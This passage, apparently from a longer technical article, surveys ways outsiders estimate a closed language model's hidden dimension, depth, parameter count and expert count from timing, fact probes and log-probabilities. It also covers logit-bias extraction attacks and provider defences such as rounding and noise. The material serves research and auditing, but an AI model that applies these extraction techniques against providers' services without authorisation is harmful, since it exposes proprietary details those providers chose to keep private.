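The prompts have to be long because other work takes up most of the time when they are short. The reply is limited to a single token so that generating it takes almost no time. The researchers try 24 prompt lengths, sending 100 requests at each and discarding the most extreme times. This stage needs about 10 million tokens, or $10 at the illustrative price.

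For the parameter count, they assume the layout of Meta's Llama models. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B and a vocabulary of V tokens, their formula is approximately

P = 2Vd + 13Ld²

The first term covers the input and output layers, and the second covers everything in between. For Llama-3.1-8B, with V = 128,256, L = 32 and d = 4,096, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct.

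An error in the hidden dimension, d, affects both steps. Suppose the estimate of d for this model is 40% too low, at about 2,458. Because the response time depends on L multiplied by d, the method then overestimates the number of layers, L, as 53 instead of 32. The resulting parameter count is about 4.8 billion. The extra layers only partly offset the low estimate of d because the parameter formula squares d.

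Given the true hidden dimension, the method did much better than average on Qwen2.5-7B, estimating its depth to within about 16% and its parameter count to within 14%. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors were often over 100% because reading the prompt no longer accounted for most of the response time. Results were also poor for two IBM Granite models, which accept only 4,096 tokens, too few for the long prompts the method needs. The Qwen3.5 models needed a different β because many of their layers use a form of attention whose computation doesn't grow with the square of the prompt length. An outsider wouldn't know in advance whether a closed model uses this kind of attention.

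The formula for the parameter count has no term for the number of experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,048, the version above gives 3.2 billion parameters. This happens to be close to the about 3.4 billion parameters active per token, but it is only about a tenth of the model's 30.5 billion total. In their tests, the researchers used each model's published proportions when available, which an outsider can't do for a closed model.

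Commercial services would be harder to time. The researchers sent one request at a time to a model on a single GPU, whereas a provider may split a model across many chips, queue requests or cache its work on earlier prompts. When the researchers used measurements from one type of Nvidia GPU to interpret times on another, the average error was still about 50%. But this required timing other models on the target's hardware, and an outsider may not find any with a public design running there. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving environments.

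### Estimating size from obscure facts

Astra's interface returns answers but no log-probabilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how many questions about obscure facts it answers correctly. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the date a particular university in Taiwan opened can't be worked out, so a model must have stored it. Earlier research suggests that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

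Ordinary benchmarks don't work for estimating a model's size, because developers keep getting better scores from smaller models. But among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear sign that newer models did better on obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Any difference was within the margin of error.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest cover facts such as the capital of Portugal, and the hardest cover little-known places, institutions and computer scientists. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fits a straight line relating open models' scores to the logarithms of their parameter counts, then uses it to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

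In the first version, from April 2026, this gave an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, a figure that spread widely on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence, two researchers posting on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring, which gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model got 10% of a tier right, got 50% wrong and declined the rest, its score for the tier should have been −0.4. The paper said that negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know. It lifted the lower end of the line and made it flatter, so each extra point at the top corresponded to more parameters.

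The second problem was the questions themselves, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. For example, one asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although there are other Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. After they removed these questions and the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They take the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and don't claim that the new estimate is the model's real size.

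Li has since revised the paper. The current version does not penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and leaves out 89 flawed questions.

| Scoring | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Li's first version: penalty, with tier scores raised to at least zero | 9.7 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence: penalty, no floor, 131 questions removed | 1.5 trillion |
| Li's revised version: no penalty, 89 questions removed | 4.7 trillion |

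The revised estimate has a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, and even that may be too narrow. Li warns that only two open models support the line above about 1 trillion parameters, and the larger has 1.6 trillion. Small differences in score also produce large differences in estimated size. On the revised line, a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, so a model that scores five points higher appears about twice as large.

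Five points can easily come from something other than size. The method estimates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters without reasoning and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li doesn't think the models shrank. Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often, and a refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. Removing the penalty therefore simplified the scoring, but cautious models still get low size estimates.

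The method predicts the sizes of open models reasonably well. When Li left each model out of the fit and predicted its size, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size. Some errors were large, though. The method estimated a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion parameters and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion. Li concedes that estimates based on prices and serving speeds have a narrower margin of error.

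### Estimating size from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, by Ivica Nikolić of the National University of Singapore, takes almost the opposite approach, using 37 texts that nearly every developer will have included in training, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Given a fragment of 4 to 24 words, the model has to predict the next word, and larger models tend to be right more often.

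Using famous texts avoids a weakness of obscure facts, which a model may not know simply because its developer never included them in its training data. The models seemed to have had similar exposure to the famous texts, since they largely agreed on which were easiest to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for four obscure texts.

Nikolić combines a model's scores into a single index and fits a curve that predicts size from this index, using 19 dense open models. When he left each model out of the fit in turn, the curve predicted its size to within a factor of two, so he halves the estimate to get a lower bound. He also finds the largest dense model that the target clearly beats and uses its size as a second lower bound. He reports the higher of the two.

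For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true total parameter count but was often far below it. The gap varied too much between models for a single correction factor to turn the bounds into estimates. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters and got a bound of 111 billion, while WizardLM-2 8x22B has 176 billion and got a bound of 151 billion.

For GPT-3.5-turbo the bound is 9 billion, close to the 7 billion or so active parameters that Finlayson's group had suggested.

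The two memory tests disagree more seriously about which models are larger. Li puts GPT-4.1 at about 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning, at 1.6 trillion. Nikolić's curve, before he halves the results, puts GPT-4.1 at 122 billion and Opus 4.6 at 866 billion. His figures are lower bounds, which can be far below the truth, so they don't contradict Li's estimates. But the tests rank the two models in opposite order, with Opus 4.6 seven times larger in Nikolić's, so at least one test is affected by something besides size. Differences in training data could affect Li's test, and a developer's efforts to stop a model reciting texts could affect Nikolić's.

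It is also unclear which kind of size the two tests measure in a mixture of experts. In Li's data, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores among such models and active parameters 41%, which makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts. Benjamin and Lawrence agree that the total is the better guide, but note that most active counts in the data fall between 10 and 40 billion, a narrow range that makes active parameters look like a worse predictor than they are. Measured by typical prediction error, the advantage of total parameters was only about 13%.

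None of these methods counts experts. The hidden dimension doesn't depend on how many there are, and NightVision's response times depend on attention, which comes before the experts in each layer. The memory tests measure how much a model has stored, and 64 large experts can store as much as 128 experts half their size. A large gap between good estimates of the total and active parameters would suggest a mixture of experts, but it wouldn't show how many experts there are, because a model that uses 4 of 64 experts and one that uses 8 of 128 both use a sixteenth of their experts on each token.

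## What output probabilities cannot determine

Clustering log-probabilities hasn't produced a reliable count of experts, and perhaps no method can. Some properties of a model can't be inferred from its output probabilities, because networks that differ in such a property can give exactly the same probabilities for every prompt. A property is identifiable if the observable outputs from unlimited queries would determine its value. To prove that a property isn't identifiable, it is enough to find two models that have different values of it and identical outputs.

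A better method might reduce the number of tokens an attack needs, but no method can distinguish two models whose outputs are the same. NightVision needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² tokens to estimate one hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues suspect that some of this reflects inefficiencies in their method and that attacks needing fewer tokens may exist.

### An expert that never runs

Output probabilities cannot determine how many experts a layer has, because an expert that is never selected doesn't affect them. Suppose a router scores three experts 5.1, 4.0 and 2.2 for some token. It picks the top two and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If we add a fourth expert whose score is −1,000 for every token, the router still picks the same two experts with the same weights, so neither the layer's output nor the final probabilities change.

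The same trick works on any mixture-of-experts model. Expert i's score for a token with vector x is usually

sᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

where the vector wᵢ and the number bᵢ are learned (some routers leave out bᵢ, which is the same as setting it to zero). The proof takes four steps:

1. The vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length, so only finitely many vectors x can ever reach the router.
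2. Among all of these, some score is the lowest that a chosen expert ever receives. Call it m.
3. Give the new expert w = 0 and b = m − 1, so that its score is always below that of every chosen expert.
4. The router therefore never picks the new expert, whatever its weights are.

Repeating this turns 8 experts into 9, or into 128. Outputs that fit 8 experts also fit any larger number.

Real servers add complications, but the provider can cancel them out. Some routers apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing experts, which would give the new expert a tiny weight, but a computer rounds exp(−1,000) to zero. If the server caps the number of tokens per expert, adding a ninth expert lowers the cap, because the formula divides by the number of experts. The provider can restore the cap by raising the capacity factor from 1.25 to about 1.41.

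Output probabilities can't even establish that a model has experts. If the large block in each layer of a dense model is replaced with eight identical copies, and a router sends each token to one of them, the result is a mixture of experts. Its probabilities are exactly the same as the dense model's, because every copy gives the same output. A dense model can also imitate a mixture of experts in principle, since a wide enough dense block can match a mixture-of-experts layer on any finite set of vectors, though the block might be impractically large.

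### Different networks, same outputs

Other changes alter a network's parameters without affecting what it computes. If a developer swaps two experts and also swaps their router parameters, the layer adds up the same outputs in a different order. Eight experts have 40,320 possible orders in each layer. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) proves that this reordering leaves the layer's function unchanged, and so does adding the same vector to every wᵢ and the same number to every bᵢ. The addition shifts all the scores by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax just as the shared constant does in the logits. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in a simpler statistical model and removes it by fixing one expert's router parameters at zero.

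Output probabilities can't determine a model's number of layers either. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so a layer that always adds zero changes nothing. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, build such a layer by setting the last matrix of its attention block, and the last matrix and bias of its feedforward block, to zero. Adding it to a 32-layer model gives a 33-layer model with more parameters and the same outputs. They use this to enlarge models partway through training without losing what the models have learned. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) reports that most earlier ways of enlarging a model do change its outputs.

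Response times can provide evidence about depth that probabilities can't, because an extra layer takes time to run even if it adds zero. They hardly help detect an unused expert, because the server never runs it. The expert takes up memory, but only the provider can see that.

### What it would take to count experts

Tran and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, two layers that compute the same function must have the same number of experts. The result requires that each layer use more than one expert per token, that the experts within each layer differ from one another almost everywhere, and that the differences between successive router vectors wᵢ be linearly independent. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a statistical model with another kind of router.

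The theorem is consistent with the unused-expert construction because it compares layers on every possible vector x. When those differences are independent, every ordering of the experts is produced by some vector, so every expert runs for some vector. Even the expert with a score of −1,000 on every real token could run for a very large vector that no prompt produces. A customer can only send tokens, which produce a tiny fraction of the possible vectors, and sees the layer's result only after all the later layers have processed it.

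Counting experts therefore requires information besides the probabilities. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, so it is reasonable to assume that every expert runs for some prompts. That assumption rules out unused experts, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to count the rest. If one expert ran for only one token in a trillion, an outsider would need about three trillion tokens for a 95% chance of triggering it, and probably wouldn't notice when it ran. The alternative is evidence from the serving system, such as the model's configuration file or a record of which experts each token used.

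A model's outputs determine its last layer only up to a change of coordinates, however many queries an outsider sends. But providers often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which limits it to a small set of values. Carlini and colleagues point out that if the weights are stored this way, in principle only one choice of coordinates would give every weight an allowed value, so an outsider could recover a nearly exact copy of the layer. Finding that choice is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case, although particular cases may be easier.

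### The hidden dimension has a lower bound

Output probabilities give stronger evidence about the hidden dimension. The rank of the logits can't exceed it, so a clean measurement of rank 4,096 rules out every smaller dimension. Concluding that the dimension is exactly 4,096 also requires assuming that the model uses every direction in its hidden space.

The table shows an invented model with a hidden dimension of 3. In each row of its projection matrix W, the third entry is the sum of the first two.

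| Token | Row of W | Logit when h = (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 3 |
| D | 1, −1, 0 | 1 |

These are the logits that the earlier two-dimensional model gave for its first prompt. More generally, a hidden vector (h₁, h₂, h₃) in this model gives the same logits as (h₁ + h₃, h₂ + h₃) in the smaller one. The logits have rank 2 however many prompts an outsider sends, so the rank method would give a hidden dimension of 2.

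A developer might factor W into two smaller matrices to reduce the number of weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, W has about 410 million weights. Replacing it with the product of a 100,000 by 2,048 matrix and a 2,048 by 4,096 matrix reduces this to about 213 million, but limits the rank to 2,048. An outsider who mistook that rank for the hidden dimension and estimated the model's parameter count from its square would get about a quarter of the correct figure.

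The hidden vectors can also span fewer dimensions than the model's width. Gesmundo and Maile widen a model by adding entries to these vectors that are zero for every input, and rescale its normalization weights so that the outputs stay the same. The rank stays at the old width until further training puts the new entries to use.

Carlini and colleagues consider a low rank very unlikely in an ordinary trained model, and their nearly exact results on models of known size support this view. No method of counting experts has a comparable record of accuracy.

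### Serving arrangements that look like structure

A property that can be identified from a model's own outputs may still be hard to measure through a commercial service, because the provider's other software also affects the reported probabilities.

Suppose a provider runs eight machines of different types behind one model name, and each machine always returns the same values for a given prompt. Repeated requests would usually produce eight clusters of values for any prompt, so a steady count of eight does not prove that the model has eight experts. The share of replies in each cluster can help distinguish the two explanations. If the provider assigns requests at random and one machine handles 30% of them, one cluster should hold about 30% of the replies for every prompt. Near-ties in a router should instead produce shares that vary from prompt to prompt.

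Outsiders have more difficulty telling whether the machines run different versions of the model. With complete sets of logits from each machine, they could compare the spaces the logits occupy, which should match if only the hardware differs. Since the 2024 restrictions, collecting complete sets has been expensive or impossible on most services.

A hidden prompt can also create clusters. If the provider tests two versions of the prompt on random halves of its traffic, the replies will fall into two groups. If the provider edits the prompt for everyone, the log-probabilities jump once to new values. If the prompt contains the date, the log-probabilities may change every day. A customer who tracks average log-probabilities can detect the jump but usually can't explain it.

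Caching tends to hide variation. If the server stores and reuses its answer to a prompt, 1,000 requests amount to one observation, and a model whose log-probabilities normally vary will look perfectly repeatable. A server may instead store only its intermediate results for the prompt. Any rounding error in those results then persists until the server discards them, so the log-probabilities come in runs, perhaps a few hundred from one cluster of values followed by a few hundred from another. An outsider can look for these runs and for unusually fast replies by recording the order and timing of every request.

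The provider may also process the probabilities before returning them. For example, rounding each log-probability to the nearest 0.125 would produce evenly spaced values much like those of a coarse number format. A single top-token list can distinguish the two. Rounding by the provider makes the returned log-probabilities multiples of 0.125, whereas rounding the logits inside the model usually makes only the differences between tokens multiples of 0.125, because the shared constant shifts every value by the same arbitrary amount.

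Processing can also affect the measured rank. In the two-dimensional model, token D's logit always equaled A's logit minus B's. On the second prompt, that was 1 − 3 = −2. If the provider raised every logit below −1 to −1, D's logit would no longer equal that difference on the second prompt, and the rank of the three prompts' logits would rise from 2 to 3. An outsider might notice that implausibly many rare tokens shared the same lowest value.

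### What defences hide, and what they cost

Withholding log-probabilities altogether gives the most protection. It stops the number-format test and the cheapest way to track changes, and makes the hidden dimension much more expensive to measure. Text-only methods still work, including the tests that estimate a model's size from memorised facts. Honest customers lose a way to measure the model's confidence and to check what they are paying for.

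Removing only logit bias is a smaller loss, although some developers use it to control the form of a reply or to imitate the effects of further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still block their attack. They are less favorable to limiting the number of biased requests per prompt. The limit couldn't depend on the hidden dimension without revealing it, and the provider would have to pool records of every customer's requests to stop one person from getting around the limit with many accounts.

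Rounding has little effect if a customer needs only one probability at a time. Rounding log-probabilities to the nearest 0.01 changes each probability by at most about 0.5%. Coarser rounding has more effect when customers add up log-probabilities over a long text. With steps of 0.1, the typical error per token is about 0.03. Over 1,000 tokens, the typical error in the sum is about 0.9 if the errors are independent, enough to change the estimated probability of the text by a factor of 2.5.

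A provider could also add random noise to the log-probabilities, but its effect depends on whether the provider draws new noise for every request. If it does, an outsider can send the same prompt n times and average the results, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n. If the noise is fixed for each prompt and token, every reply contains the same error, and averaging does not reduce it.

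| Identical requests averaged | Remaining error, new noise each time | Remaining error, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Carlini and colleagues simulated fixed noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage to see how much it degraded the last layer they extracted. They warn that adding noise to the logits can also make a model less useful. Noise of 0.1 typically changes a probability by about 10% of its value.

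Fixed noise wouldn't necessarily conceal the hidden dimension. With 6,000 prompts and 6,000 tokens, noise of 0.1 produces singular values of up to about 15. Quadrupling both counts doubles that to about 31, but roughly quadruples the singular values of the model's real directions. With enough prompts and tokens, even the weaker directions have singular values that exceed those of the noise.

Fixed noise would not stop customers from detecting changes to the model, because they compare probabilities for the same prompt in two periods, and an error that is the same in both cancels out. Fixed noise therefore seems better than noise drawn anew for each query if a provider wants to hide exact values without blocking audits, as long as the provider does not change the noise between audits. It would still interfere with comparisons between the service and a trusted copy of the model.

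Batch-invariant serving removes the variation caused by batch size, along with any clusters that variation produces. Customers get repeatable answers, but the server runs more slowly. This kind of serving doesn't conceal the model's hidden dimension, and outsiders would need fewer requests to carry out the logit-bias attack because they would have less inconsistency to correct for.

The most thorough defence is to change the model so that its logits no longer have a low rank. Carlini and colleagues describe adding a nonlinear step before the final matrix and making that matrix at least as wide as the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, this design would need more than 10 billion weights, which is more than Llama-3.1-8B has in total. Finlayson and colleagues mention more efficient designs, but a provider would have to train a new model to use them.

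### Secrecy and access

Providers have reasons for secrecy besides keeping rivals from learning a model's hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues think that knowing the last layer might improve other attacks or reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. Complete probabilities also make it easier to train a copy of the model and to reconstruct hidden prompts, which may belong to the provider's business customers. It is hard to know in advance which settings are safe, because logit bias and log-probabilities both looked harmless until researchers combined them.

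Finlayson and colleagues reply that copying and prompt reconstruction were already known threats, which their methods only make more efficient. They argue that the space of a model's logits could let customers check on a provider, and could also let the provider prove which model it is serving without releasing the weights. A match is strong evidence that two models are related, because different models are unlikely to share a space by accident. But a company that had taken someone else's open model could fine-tune it slightly to change the space, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the models are unrelated.

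The auditors have the better case on top-token lists without logit bias, because these lists are enough to track changes and test the number format but don't contain enough values to rebuild the logits as the 2024 attacks did. Returning more log-probabilities wouldn't reveal how many experts a model has, so withholding them doesn't keep that number secret. An auditor who needs it should ask the provider for the model's configuration file or routing records, in confidence if necessary.
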